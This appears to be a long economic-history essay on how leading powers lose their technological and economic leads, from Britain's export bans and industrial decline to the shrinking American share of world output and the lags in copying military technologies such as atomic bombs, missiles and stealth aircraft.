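|---|---|---|---|
| Total output at purchasing power parity | Never | – | None |
| Manufacturing output per worker | Possibly never ahead of the United States | Before 1870 | Unknown, perhaps none |
| Steel output | 1850s, when cheap steel began | 1886 | About 30 years |
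| Share of world manufacturing | About 1860 | About 1892 | About 30 years |
| Pig iron output | About 1800 | 1890 | About 90 years |
| Output per head, whole economy | First half of the nineteenth century | About 1900 | 50 to 100 years |
| Industrial output per head | By 1800 | About 1910 | At least 110 years |

Britain kept its lead longest in some services. Broadberry reports that British ships carried 47.6 percent of the world's seaborne trade in 1912 and 39.4 percent in 1936, long after American and German steelmakers had overtaken British ones.

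### Britain's share of world output

Maddison estimates that Britain produced 2.9 percent of world output in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820, 9.0 percent in 1870 and 8.2 percent in 1913, measured at purchasing power parity. These figures include Ireland but not the empire. China's economy was larger than Britain's throughout because China had far more people. The American share rose from 1.8 percent in 1820 to 8.9 percent in 1870 and 18.9 percent in 1913.

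Britain's share of world output roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. Over that period its economy grew only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the world's, and about 1.1 points faster in the quickest stretch, from 1820 to 1870. Part of the gain came from the rise in Britain's share of world population, from about 1.4 to 2.5 percent. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has used Britain's rise as a precedent in arguments about AI.

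The rise in manufacturing was much steeper, about twelvefold between 1750 and 1880. Britain could dominate world industry while producing less than a tenth of world output because most people elsewhere still worked on the land.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9 to 13.6 percent between 1880 and 1913, even though its output grew by about 74 percent. Over the same period, American output grew more than sixfold and German output fivefold. An index of British industrial production in the Modern History Sourcebook, with the 1905–13 average set at 100, rose from 3.8 in the 1780s to 27.5 around 1850. That implies growth of about 2.2 percent a year from 1850 to the eve of the First World War.

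Britain's own growth also slowed. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* notes that income per head grew by 2.06 percent a year in the two decades after the Great Exhibition of 1851, the fastest sustained growth Britain had known, and then grew more slowly. Between 1899 and 1929, by the figures Broadberry uses, output grew by only 1 percent a year, partly because of the war. American output doubled about every 18 years between 1870 and 1913. Britain could have kept its share only by growing faster than it ever had or by slowing the others down.

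### The bans on emigration and machinery exports

Britain tried for more than a century to slow its rivals' progress. Around 1718 John Law, the Scottish financier who was then running much of the French economy, recruited British watchmakers, metalworkers and other craftsmen for France. Parliament responded with an act that, according to the economic history *The Industrial Revolution*, prohibited artisans from going overseas. Craftsmen already abroad who ignored an order to return lost their property and their rights as British subjects. Later acts imposed heavy fines and prison terms on recruiters. Between 1750 and 1786 Parliament also banned the export of tools and machines for making textiles and working iron, and in some cases the export of drawings and models.

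Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, attacked the laws restricting machinery exports in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of a book he published in 1832. The laws were officially meant to keep foreigners from using British machines to compete with British manufacturers. Babbage argued that Parliament was sacrificing the people who made machines to the people who used them. Machine makers lost foreign sales that would have paid for better designs.

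By then the government had stopped trying to keep workers from emigrating. A House of Commons committee considered the issue in 1824, and *The Industrial Revolution* describes William Huskisson, the minister for trade, and other followers of Adam Smith as quite ready to admit that the emigration laws were unjust. Parliament repealed them that year, though some textbooks say 1825. The ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843, though officials licensed some types of machine for export from 1825.

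Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, examined the records of the Board of Trade, the department that did most to coordinate the bans. He found that officials were very ingenious, but that the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. After 1824, for example, a mechanic could legally go to Belgium and build the spinning machine that his employer could not legally export.

### How the technology got out

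The most famous emigrant was Samuel Slater. He had served an apprenticeship in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning machines had started the factory system at Cromford in 1771. Slater sailed for New York in 1789, by most accounts dressed as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned spinning machines that local mechanics had built on Arkwright's principle, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them, and the mill at Pawtucket began spinning in December 1790. He had trouble with the machine that combs the cotton until he found that its wire teeth sat at the wrong angle. Brown had the machines but needed someone who had worked in Strutt's mill, just as builders of the first cyclotrons needed a student from Berkeley.

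Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British textile mills as a respectable visitor between 1810 and 1812 and memorised what he could of the power loom, which wove cloth by machine. At home he hired Paul Moody, a skilled mechanic, and they had a working loom by 1814. Their factory at Waltham, Massachusetts, turned raw cotton into finished cloth under one roof, which few British mills did. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, so the Americans were hardly behind.

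William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, did the most to spread British methods in continental Europe. He was one of the many workers who, as Macmillan puts it, "slipped out of the country illegally". In 1799 he began building spinning machines at Verviers, in what is now Belgium. In 1817 his son John bought a former bishop's palace near Liège and turned it into a works that made steam engines, iron and later locomotives. More British mechanics came to work for John, and some later set up their own firms. By 1860 Belgium was second only to Britain in Bairoch's index of industry per head.

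Importing mechanics did not guarantee success. Fritz Harkort, whom Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization* calls a pioneer of the German machinery industry, opened a workshop in the Ruhr in 1819 and hired expensive English workers to build steam engines. The engines won him fame, but he lost so much money that his backers eventually forced him out.

The French state made the most systematic effort to acquire British techniques. John Holker, a Manchester cloth finisher who had fled after fighting for the Jacobite rebels in 1745, returned secretly to recruit workers for a cotton works at Rouen. In 1755 the French government made him an inspector of manufactures, and he spent years bringing in more workers and machines. Other agents reported on British coal mines, ironworks and steelmaking. The historian J. R. Harris emphasised that much of British technique lay in the skills of workers who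 had grown up using coal. Furnacemen judged the heat by eye, for example, and French workers trained on wood and charcoal did not know how to do this with coal.

### How much the bans delayed anyone

Rivals mostly copied British machines in less than a generation. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a cotton mill on Arkwright's system near Düsseldorf in about 1784, 13 years after Arkwright's original at Cromford. An American mill on the same system followed six years later. James Watt's firm, by contrast, exported its steam engines openly. Prussian engineers had a copy of Watt's engine running at a mine in Hettstedt in 1785, nine years after his first commercial engines, although it worked poorly until they brought in a British mechanic. The steam engine therefore took nine years to copy and the banned cotton machinery 13 to 19, which suggests that the bans may have added several years. This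 is little more than a guess, because the machines and the countries were different.

Coke smelting took far longer to reach France. Abraham Darby first made iron with coke instead of charcoal at Coalbrookdale in 1709, and the French did so successfully only in 1785, at Le Creusot, with the help of the English ironmaster William Wilkinson. French ironmasters still used a lot of charcoal in the 1840s, although they knew how coke smelting worked. Cost explains much of that delay. The economic historian Robert Allen has argued that British inventions saved labour, which was expensive in Britain, by using coal, which was cheap there, so they often did not pay elsewhere until engineers had improved them. His main example is the spinning jenny, a hand-operated machine for spinning several threads at once. There were about 20,000 jennies in England in the late 1780s and about 900 in France, even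 though the French government had promoted them for more than a decade. Other economists have disputed his figures for what a jenny earned in France, but the French already had the machine, so lack of information does not explain why they used so few.

British dominance also peaked well after the bans ended. Britain's share of world manufacturing doubled between 1830 and 1860 and was highest around 1880, nearly 40 years after Parliament allowed machinery exports. The American record does not support the argument that repeal hastened Britain's losses after 1880 because foreign factories take decades to build. The United States had spinning mills from 1790 and power looms from 1814, well before repeal. It passed Britain in total manufacturing about a century after Slater's mill opened, and spent most of that century building railways, taking in immigrants and opening mines.

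Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines was harder to enforce than the modern ban on exporting EUV machines to China. Only one company makes EUV machines, whereas in the 1820s hundreds of British workshops could build a spinning machine and thousands of workers knew how to run one.

### Resources, science and management

The size and natural wealth of the United States explain much of its advantage in industry. It had rich iron ore near the Great Lakes, abundant coal and, by 1913, a home market of 97 million people without internal tariffs. A factory that could sell one standard product to so many customers could afford specialised machines. *International trade* cites calculations by the statistician A. W. Flux that annual output per worker in pig iron was 39 tons in Britain in 1907 and 84.5 tons in the United States in 1909. In steel products the figures were 25 and 77 tons.

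American workers also had more capital to work with. Total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together, adjusts for this. Broadberry estimates that the United States was still about 10 percent behind Britain on this measure in 1910 and moved ahead only later. He notes that this fits the economist Deirdre McCloskey's 1970 argument that Victorian Britain did not fail, because the United States was still catching up in overall efficiency. In industry alone, though, American total factor productivity was already about 50 percent higher than Britain's in 1870, so capital does not explain the gap there.

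Tariffs kept British goods out of rivals' markets. In 1903 British industrial exports faced an average duty of 73 percent in the United States, 25 percent in Germany and 131 percent in Russia. British firms instead sold more to the empire, whose share of British exports rose from 26 percent in 1870 to 37 percent in 1913. Broadberry points out that British manufacturing was not falling behind in output per worker over this period, although advocates of protection at the time thought free trade was ruining British industry. He also points out that free trade helped by moving workers out of farming earlier than in other countries.

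Others blame British education and science. William Perkin discovered the first successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, but by 1913 German firms made more than 80 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. German universities and technical colleges trained more chemists than Britain could, and firms such as Bayer hired them for their research laboratories. Germany also built an electrical industry about twice the size of Britain's. But these industries cannot explain the American lead in industrial productivity, which was already large in 1870, when few people anywhere worked in them.

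A related charge is that British owners clung to old methods. By 1913 nearly nine tenths of American cotton spindles were of the newer ring type, against about a fifth in Britain. Ring spindles could be run by less skilled workers but needed stronger cotton. British mills had plenty of skilled spinners and specialised in fine yarn, for which the older machines were better, so keeping them may have made economic sense. British dye makers had less excuse, since British textile mills were the world's largest customers for dyes and Britain had the coal tar from which chemists made them.

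*How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (Broadberry 1998) concluded that both countries did so mainly by moving workers off farms and raising productivity in services, rather than by pulling ahead in manufacturing. American service workers were 16 percent less productive than British ones in 1890 and 7 percent more productive in 1910. *Manufacturing and the Convergence Hypothesis* (Broadberry 1993) found no lasting trend in the ratios of manufacturing productivity between the three countries. The table above fits this in the long run, since American industry was 54 percent more productive than Britain's in 1870 and 63 percent more productive in 1990, though it was nearly two and a half times as productive in 1950.

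The movement of workers out of farming best explains why Britain's lead across the whole economy ended when it did. It also makes the loss look less like a British failure, because Britain had made this shift early and could make it only once, while its rivals could still gain from it. But it doesn't explain why American factories were so much more productive to begin with, or why Germany rather than Britain came to dominate the dye trade.

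### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposes an explanation for both Britain's rise and its loss of the lead. He argues that the gains that shift economic power come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that have uses in almost every industry. These take decades to raise productivity because firms have to redesign their work around them. The country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology fastest and most widely, even if others invented it. Many other scholars of international politics hold that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, which lets it collect large profits before others catch up.

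In explaining the first industrial revolution, Ding gives most weight to the spread of iron machinery, and argues that Britain had more mechanics and engineers who could build, adapt and repair machines for ordinary firms. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, the most scientific new industry, and by the conventional theory it should have become the leading economy. The United States did instead, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and professional societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so methods that worked in one factory could be used in others.

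The slow spread of steam power supports his view of timing. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but by 1830 British steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower. By 1870 they supplied about 2 million, and British growth was fastest in those later decades. The theory also explains Germany better than other theories do, since German chemical firms earned large profits while output per worker in the German economy stayed about a quarter below Britain's.

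Broadberry's results are harder to reconcile with Ding's account. If the United States overtook Britain largely by moving people out of farming and improving its services, the spread of machine tools through manufacturing cannot have been the main cause. Ding could answer that railways, telegraphs and offices were also adopting new general technologies, which would explain the gains in services, but his account relies on machine tools. The timing is also a problem, because American industry was about 50 percent more productive than British industry by 1870, when gun-makers' methods had reached only a few other trades. That early lead must have come from resources and market size.

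Historians also disagree about whether productivity rose across many industries during Britain's industrial revolution, as Ding's theory requires. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley attributed most of the gain before 1830 to a few industries, above all cotton, iron and transport. Peter Temin replied that Britain was exporting more of many other manufactured goods, which it could hardly have done if productivity in those industries had not risen. The trade figures support Temin, but they do not measure how much each industry improved.

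Ding's claim is narrower than some summaries suggest. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book is about how new technology made Britain the leader in productivity, if technology was the driving cause, and that it does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. He leaves room for coal, colonies, trade and naval power to have mattered as much or more.

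## How the American share of world output fell after 1945

The United States replaced Britain as the leading industrial power and came to hold a much larger share of world manufacturing than Britain ever had. Bairoch estimates that Britain's share peaked at 22.9 percent in 1880, while the American share was still 44.7 percent in 1953. The American share of total world output has nearly halved since 1950 by one measure, but by another it is about the same as in 1980.

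### Half of the world's output in 1945

The common claim that the United States made half of the world's output in 1945 seems to come from a statement about manufacturing. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy, apparently following the economic historian William Ashworth, put the American share at the end of the war at more than half of the world's manufacturing but only about a third of its production of all goods. Later versions are easy to misread as claims about total output. *US Militarization and GDP* (2013), a sociologist's blog post, quotes David McNally's *Global Slump*, in which American manufacturing accounts for "fully half of world output". The diplomat George Kennan wrote in 1948 that the United States had about half of the world's wealth, but wealth includes gold, buildings and machines accumulated over many years, so it differs from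 output.

Nobody has reliable figures for total world output in 1945, but Maddison's estimates for nearby years make it look impossible that the United States produced half of it. In 1990 dollars, American output was about $1.6 trillion in 1945, and all other countries together produced about $3.9 trillion in 1950. If the American share had been half, the rest of the world would have produced only about 42 percent as much in 1945 as it did in 1950. Output may have fallen that far in Germany and Japan, but it had not in India, Latin America and Africa, and Britain was producing more than before the war.

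A plausible estimate of the American share of world output in 1945 is about a third, up from about 21 percent in 1940. If other countries produced as much in 1945 as in 1940, the share rose to about 32 percent, and if they produced a fifth less, it rose to about 37 percent. On these assumptions, wartime destruction explains at most a third of the rise. The rest came from American growth, though much of that was recovery from the Depression and arms production. American output fell by about a fifth in 1946, when the government stopped ordering weapons.

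The American share of world manufacturing in 1945, at half, was also less exceptional than it looks. Bairoch put the share at 39.3 percent in 1928, during the last peacetime boom, before the Depression cut it to 31.4 percent in 1938. The 1945 share was therefore some ten points above the 1928 level.

### The share since 1950

In the table below, the shares at purchasing power parity are Maddison's estimates through 2000 and International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures after that. The American shares at market exchange rates through 2010 are from Lawrence's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018), and the Chinese ones are based on World Bank data. The last row uses IMF projections, taken from Коваленко's *World’s largest economies in 2026* for market rates and from the Uzbek news site Yuz.uz for purchasing power parity.

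| Year | United States, purchasing power parity (%) | United States, market rates (%) | China, purchasing power parity (%) | China, market rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 27.3 | – | 4.6 | – |
| 1960 | 24.3 | 40 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1970 | 22.4 | 39 | 4.6 | 3 |
| 1980 | 21.1 | 26 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 1990 | 21.4 | 26 | 7.8 | 2 |
| 2000 | 21.9 | 31 | 11.8 | 4 |
| 2010 | about 17 | 23 | about 14 | 9 |
| 2026 | 14.5 | 26 | 19.9 | 17 |

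The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, puts world output for 2026 about 2 percent higher than the projections behind the last row do. If the American figure has not changed, the higher total lowers the American shares by about half a point or less.

At purchasing power parity, the American share fell until about 1980, held steady for 20 years and then fell again. The figures after 2000 come from a different source, which slightly exaggerates the second American fall and hides much of China's rise. Fortune (2026) puts China's share at about 19.45 percent in 2024, nearly triple its share in 2000. That implies about 7 percent in 2000, while Maddison gives 12. Economists have revised their estimates of Chinese price levels several times, and each revision changes the estimated shares for past years as well as the present.

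At market rates, the American share dropped by a third in the 1970s and has moved up and down since then without a clear trend. Lawrence calls the drop the most significant shift in the series, but much of it reflected changes in currency values. Under the system of fixed exchange rates that collapsed between 1971 and 1973, a dollar bought 360 yen and more than 3.6 German marks. By 1980 it bought about 227 yen and 1.8 marks, so Japanese and German output counted for far more in dollars. At purchasing power parity, the American share fell by only about one percentage point in that decade. A strong dollar had the opposite effect in 1985, raising the share at market rates to about a third. Estimates for 1970 also differ. Lawrence gives 39 percent, while GZERO Media's *An American Sense of Scale*, citing the World Bank, gives 36.4.

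Purchasing power parity is a better measure of how much a country produces and what its government can buy at home, such as soldiers' labour or locally built ships. Market exchange rates are better for measuring what it can buy abroad. China's economy passed that of the United States around 2014 at purchasing power parity, but is still about a third smaller at market rates.

### Reconstruction, catch-up and China

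The American share of world output fell from perhaps a third in 1945 to 27.3 percent in 1950, as American arms production ended and other countries rebuilt. This first part of the fall was a return to normal. Reconstruction continued after 1950, and Germany and Japan did not regain their pre-war output until about 1953.

Between 1950 and 1973 the American share fell by another five percentage points, while Japan's rose from 3 percent to almost 8. Western Europe's share hardly changed, although its economy grew very quickly by its own standards. Its output per person rose from 48 percent of the American level in 1950 to 68 percent in 1973, while Japan's rose from 20 to 69 percent. Western Europe narrowed the gap in output per person without gaining a larger share of world output because its population grew more slowly than the world's. The Globalist's *Global Balance Sheet* gives the same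 reason for the region's long decline, from 34 percent of world output in 1913 to 20 percent in 1998.

The American share of world output barely changed from 1973 to 2000, even though China's grew rapidly after its economic reforms began in 1978. China gained mainly at the expense of the Soviet Union, whose economy collapsed, and of Europe and Japan, where growth slowed. It was regaining part of the share it had lost earlier. According to Maddison's summary, quoted by Silicon Canals, China's share fell from a third of world output in 1820 to a twentieth in 1952.

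China accounts for roughly 40 percent of the fall in the American share of world output since 1980. At purchasing power parity, that share fell from 21 percent in 1980 to 14.5 percent in 2026. With China left out of the world total, it fell from about 22 percent to 18 percent. India and other growing economies account for most of the rest. But the American share of advanced economies' combined output rose from 35 percent in the mid-1980s to 38 percent in 2024, according to IMF data cited by Voronoi.

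A country's share of world output is its share of world population multiplied by the ratio of its output per head to the world average:

| Year | American share of world population (%) | American output per head (world average = 1) | American share of world output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 27.3 |
| 1973 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 22.1 |
| 2000 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| 2026 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 14.5 |

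Even if American output per head had stayed at 4.5 times the world average, the country's share of world output would have fallen to about 19 percent, because the population of the rest of the world grew faster. Slower population growth therefore explains somewhat more than half of the fall since 1950. Since 2000, however, most of the fall has happened because output per head grew faster in China and India than in the United States.

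### Why some countries caught up

Moses Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained why countries that are behind can grow faster. When a leading country replaces an old machine with the best available, it gains only the improvements made since it bought the old one. A follower's machine was out of date even when it was new, so replacing it brings a larger gain. Profitable modernisation also attracts investment, and a poorer country can move underemployed farm workers into industry. The advantage shrinks as the follower gets closer to the leader, so catching up slows.

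Many backward countries stay backward, so Abramovitz added that a follower needs "social capability", which is roughly the education, technical skill, business organisation and financial institutions that let people use the leader's methods. The countries with the greatest potential to catch up are "technologically backward but socially advanced". After 1945 Western Europe and Japan fitted that description, because they had skilled workers and experienced large firms but their factories were bombed or obsolete.

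He tested the idea on Maddison's estimates of output per hour in 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. The lower a country's output per hour in 1870, the faster it grew over the next 109 years. The rank correlation between starting level and growth was −0.97, where −1 would be an exact reversal of the order. The spread among the 15 countries other than the United States shrank by more than two thirds. As he acknowledged, errors in the early estimates can inflate such a correlation, since a country whose starting level is underestimated will also seem to have grown too fast. But random errors would not make the spread shrink.

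The other countries converged unevenly, and more with one another than with the United States. On average they made no net gain on it between 1870 and 1979, and the war widened the average productivity gap by 39 percent between 1938 and 1950. Catch-up was fastest from 1950 to 1979, when the correlation between a country's initial productivity and its later growth was −0.92, but in the last six years of that period it was only −0.13. Abramovitz attributed the postwar catch-up to the combination of large gaps, greater social capability and favourable conditions, including open trade, stable currencies and spare farm labour. Defeat had also weakened cartels and other established interests in some countries.

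Social capability is hard to measure in advance, which weakens the theory. Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew exactly what it was, and suggested years of schooling as a rough guide for Western countries. If a country's social capability is judged only by whether it caught up, the theory cannot be proved wrong. The 16 countries he studied had all industrialised successfully, so they could not test the theory. He did predict that the greatest opportunities would now pass to Latin America and Asia. He was right about much of Asia, but Latin America's share of world output is no larger than it was in 1973.

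### American managers and American machines in Italy

Management, one ingredient of social capability, is easier to test. Michela Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019) uses an unexpected cut in American aid to separate the effect of learning American methods from that of owning American machines. The Productivity Program, part of the Marshall Plan of aid to Europe, offered small and medium-sized Italian manufacturers training trips to American firms, subsidised loans for advanced American machines, or both. Firms in five regions could apply. In 1952, after officials had reviewed the applications, the United States cut the budget, and only firms in five provinces, one in each region, received anything.

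This gave Giorcelli a comparison group of firms that wanted the same help but did not get it. She collected archival records on all 6,065 eligible firms, including balance sheets from five years before the program to 15 years after it. Before the cut, firms inside and outside the chosen provinces were very similar.

In *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, published in Microeconomic Insights, she reports that 90 percent of the firms that had sent managers to America survived for at least 15 years, against 68 percent of the comparison firms. Their productivity (revenue after allowing for labour and capital) rose by 15 percent relative to the comparison group within a year and by 49.3 percent over 15 years. Firms that received only machines improved for about ten years and then levelled off. Firms that both sent managers and received machines gained more than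 the sum of the separate effects.

More than 90 percent of the trained firms adopted the American practices within three years, and they were still using them 15 years later. The practices were ordinary ones, such as maintaining machines regularly, tracking orders, training staff and researching the market. Better results made it easier for the firms to borrow, so they later invested more.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The budget cut selected provinces rather than individual firms, so anything else that favoured those five provinces would distort the comparison. Better marketing may also have let trained firms charge higher prices, raising their revenue without making them more efficient. More comparison firms failed, though, and the survivors were probably the better ones, which would make the training look less effective than it was.

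The new methods hardly spread to neighbouring firms. After 15 years, 88 percent of the managers who had gone to America still worked for the same company, and they had no reason to teach their competitors. In Britain, too, machines had spread mainly when skilled workers moved. Because the methods spread so little, the program cannot explain much of Italy's national growth by itself. Giorcelli's *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* reports that participating firms in Britain, France, Germany and Italy claimed productivity gains of 5 to 10 percent a year from the program. Those claims lack a comparison group, and productivity was rising quickly all over western Europe at the time.

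### Two American advantages that faded at different speeds

Abramovitz's theory is mostly about follower countries. In *The Rise and Fall of American Technological Leadership* (1992), Nelson and Wright asked what the United States had lost as the leader. They argued that its postwar lead combined a long-standing advantage in mass production with a newer one in science-based industries such as electronics and aerospace.

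America's advantage in mass production depended on the cheap raw materials and large home market that had helped its industry overtake Britain's. *Historical Foundations of American Technology* (Wright, 2007) explains how other countries gained similar conditions. By the 1960s the United States was a net importer of nearly every important mineral, so its manufacturers paid world prices. Freer trade and cheaper shipping gave German and Japanese firms access to almost the same customers. Mass production then spread quickly, and American steel and car makers lost ground.

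Science-based industry hid this loss for a time. Federal research money, wider college education and large company laboratories gave the United States a clear lead by the mid-1950s. But science-based methods rely less on tacit knowledge, so they spread more easily. Other governments could also train scientists and fund laboratories, and many of their students attended American universities. The American lead in scientists and engineers per worker was very large in 1965 but had shrunk greatly by 1990. By then Japan had already overtaken American makers of memory chips. Nelson and Wright concluded that the advanced countries had come to "share a common technology".

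The forecast soon failed. From 1995 American productivity grew by 2 to 2.5 percent a year for a decade, mainly because of information technology, and Europe did not keep up. Wright later explained the mistake by distinguishing the industries that create a technology from those that use it. American retailers and wholesalers reorganised around computers faster than foreign ones, and he cites a McKinsey study that attributed most of the productivity acceleration in those trades to new management methods at Wal-Mart. American-owned firms operating abroad also used computers more effectively than their local competitors, so the advantage came from management rather than closeness to the inventors.

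Selling a technology abroad can even hurt the industries at home that could use it. In the 1870s British machine makers began to build ring spindles under American licence. They improved the spindles and sold them around the world, which helped foreign mills ruin the Lancashire cotton industry a few decades later.

In 2007 Wright again expected convergence, because foreigners were filing more applications for American patents and Asia had twice as many internet users as North America. The forecast was partly right, since China has built large internet companies of its own, but American output per hour has continued to grow faster than Western Europe's.

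### How large the remaining lead is

At purchasing power parity, American output per head was about twelve times China's in 2000 and is about three times China's now. At that rate, the logarithm of the ratio halves in a little over 20 years. On a rough calculation, the United States passed China's current level in the mid-1960s, which puts China about 60 years behind, compared with 106 years in 2000 according to Comin and colleagues.

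The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2016 that even the output figures understated the American position. Gross domestic product, designed for manufacturing economies, undercounts information and software. It also counts output where it is produced, regardless of who owns it. Half of China's exports came from processing trade, in which factories assemble imported parts for export, and foreign-controlled firms carried out 84 percent of that trade in 2010. American firms owned 46 percent of the shares in the world's 500 largest listed companies. The United States received $105 billion a year in royalties and licence fees, a measure of who supplies technology, while China received less than $1 billion.

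They also argued that military power depends on decades of accumulated spending, which a rival can't match quickly by growing richer. In 2014 the United States accounted for 34 percent of the world's military spending and China for 12 percent.

Their argument about pollution is weaker. They cite a Chinese estimate that pollution cost just over 3 percent of output in 2004, which would have cut that year's growth from 10 percent to 7. That would be true only if pollution had cost nothing the year before. If it cost 3 percent in both years, growth was still about 10 percent. Pollution made Chinese output somewhat smaller than it looked, but had little effect on its growth rate. Since then the air in Chinese cities has become much cleaner, so leaving pollution out of the output figures may now understate China's progress.

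At market exchange rates, China's share of world output has risen from 13.4 to about 17 percent since 2014, but the American share has also risen, from 22.5 to about 26 percent. The American lead is still about nine points.

The opposing case rests on manufacturing. China overtook the United States in manufacturing output in 2010 and now accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world total, against roughly 16 or 17 percent for the United States. These figures measure the value factories add to the parts and materials they buy, at market exchange rates. The economist Richard Baldwin estimated in 2024 that, measured by total production, China made about 35 percent of the world's manufactured goods, more than the next nine countries combined. China makes more than half of the world's steel and new ships (by tonnage), while American yards build almost no merchant ships.

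Some of the evidence that Brooks and Wohlforth used has also changed. Assembly of imported parts has fallen to about a fifth of Chinese exports. China's research spending, less than half the American level in 2011, was nearly equal by 2023 at purchasing power parity. The gap in royalties has changed much less. China now receives more than $10 billion a year, while the United States receives over $130 billion.

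In peacetime, a company that owns a design and licenses it can earn more than the factory that makes the product, and American firms do this better than any others. In a long war, however, governments need steel, ships and ammunition, and they can seize foreign-owned factories on their own territory. After 1941, when the United States had the world's largest manufacturing sector, its government converted car plants to make tanks and aircraft engines. China now has the largest manufacturing sector, though its best factories still depend on some foreign machines and its navy has far less experience of operating across oceans than the American navy.

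## How fast rivals copy across many technologies and firms

Atomic bombs, jet engines and British steel may be famous cases because they were unusual. Several researchers have instead each collected many leads and measured them all in the same way. Their results range from about one year to 45 years, mostly because they differ on who counts as a rival and what counts as catching up.

### Military technologies

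A table in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the year in which each of ten countries first had each of six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important. The gaps in months below are his estimates, and the third country's lag is calculated from his dates.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap in months | Third country | Third country's lag in years |
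|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union | 49 | Britain, 1952 | 7 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union | 36 | Britain, 1957 | 5 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States | 4 | France, 1965 | 8 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States | 1 | China, 2003 | 42 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union | 4 | Britain, 1968 | 9 |
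| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union | 60 | Britain, 1979 | 9 |

The median gap between the superpowers is 20 months, but the third country's median lag is eight and a half years. Even this understates the third country's lag, because Britain bought its 1968 missiles from the United States.

The length of the shortest gaps depends on which events are compared. The first American in space, in May 1961, flew for 15 minutes and did not reach orbit. An American first orbited the Earth in February 1962, ten months after the first Soviet cosmonaut did. For missiles, the choice of event also changes which country led. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, about 15 months before an American one flew its full range, but the United States deployed them first.

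Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. In his much older examples, China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Lags have become much shorter since then, but he doubted that they could shrink to nothing. If two projects take different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of the chapter on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse, and that the code might not suit its computers.

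Of Bostrom's examples, public-key cryptography is the closest to software. It lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics discovered the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978, so the British lead lasted only a few years.

*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis for the US Air Force's Air University, covers fewer cases in more depth. Brow put Britain's lead over Germany in early-warning radar at about nine months, the American atomic monopoly at less than five years, and the American lead in stealth aircraft at nearly 20 years.

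Britain's radar lead came from how it used its equipment. German sets were smaller and more accurate, but the British had linked their stations to control rooms that sent fighters up only when bombers were coming, and Germany had no such central system. German crews detected the British signals, but their general of signals did not believe they came from radar, because the wavelength was 12 metres and German sets used much shorter ones. Brow's figure of nine months is rough, since the Battle of Britain lasted less than four.

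His figure for stealth depends even more on the choice of dates. An aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, measures how strongly it reflects radar, and the distance at which a radar can detect it is proportional to σ^(1/4). Halving the cross-section shortens that distance by only 16 percent, and cutting the distance to a tenth requires a 10,000-fold reduction. Most designers thought trying to reduce the cross-section was pointless until engineers at the American company Lockheed found in the mid-1970s that an aircraft made of flat, angled panels could achieve reductions on that scale. Lockheed's F-117 entered service in 1983.

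Brow dates the end of the stealth lead to 2002, when an American think tank published its first papers on Chinese and Russian defences designed to keep American forces at a distance. That date reflects American worry about countermeasures, as no rival had a stealth aircraft in service at the time. China first had one in late 2016, 33 years after the F-117 entered service. The lead lasted only 11 years if it is counted from the Gulf War of 1991, which showed the world what stealth could do, to 2002.

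Brow considered four influences on the length of a lead: political context, industrial resources, secrecy, and how well a country fits the technology into its strategy. He ranked strategic fit and an unstable political environment highest and thought that secrecy added little. Three cases are too few to rank four causes, but they do suggest that the strength of the rival matters a great deal. On an index of military resources that he uses, the Soviet Union had 12 percent of the world's total in 1946 and 18 percent in 1950, enough to pay for a bomb. The American lead in stealth lasted longer partly because the Soviet Union, the rival best able to copy it, collapsed. The countries that then faced American stealth aircraft, such as Iraq and Serbia, could not have built their own.

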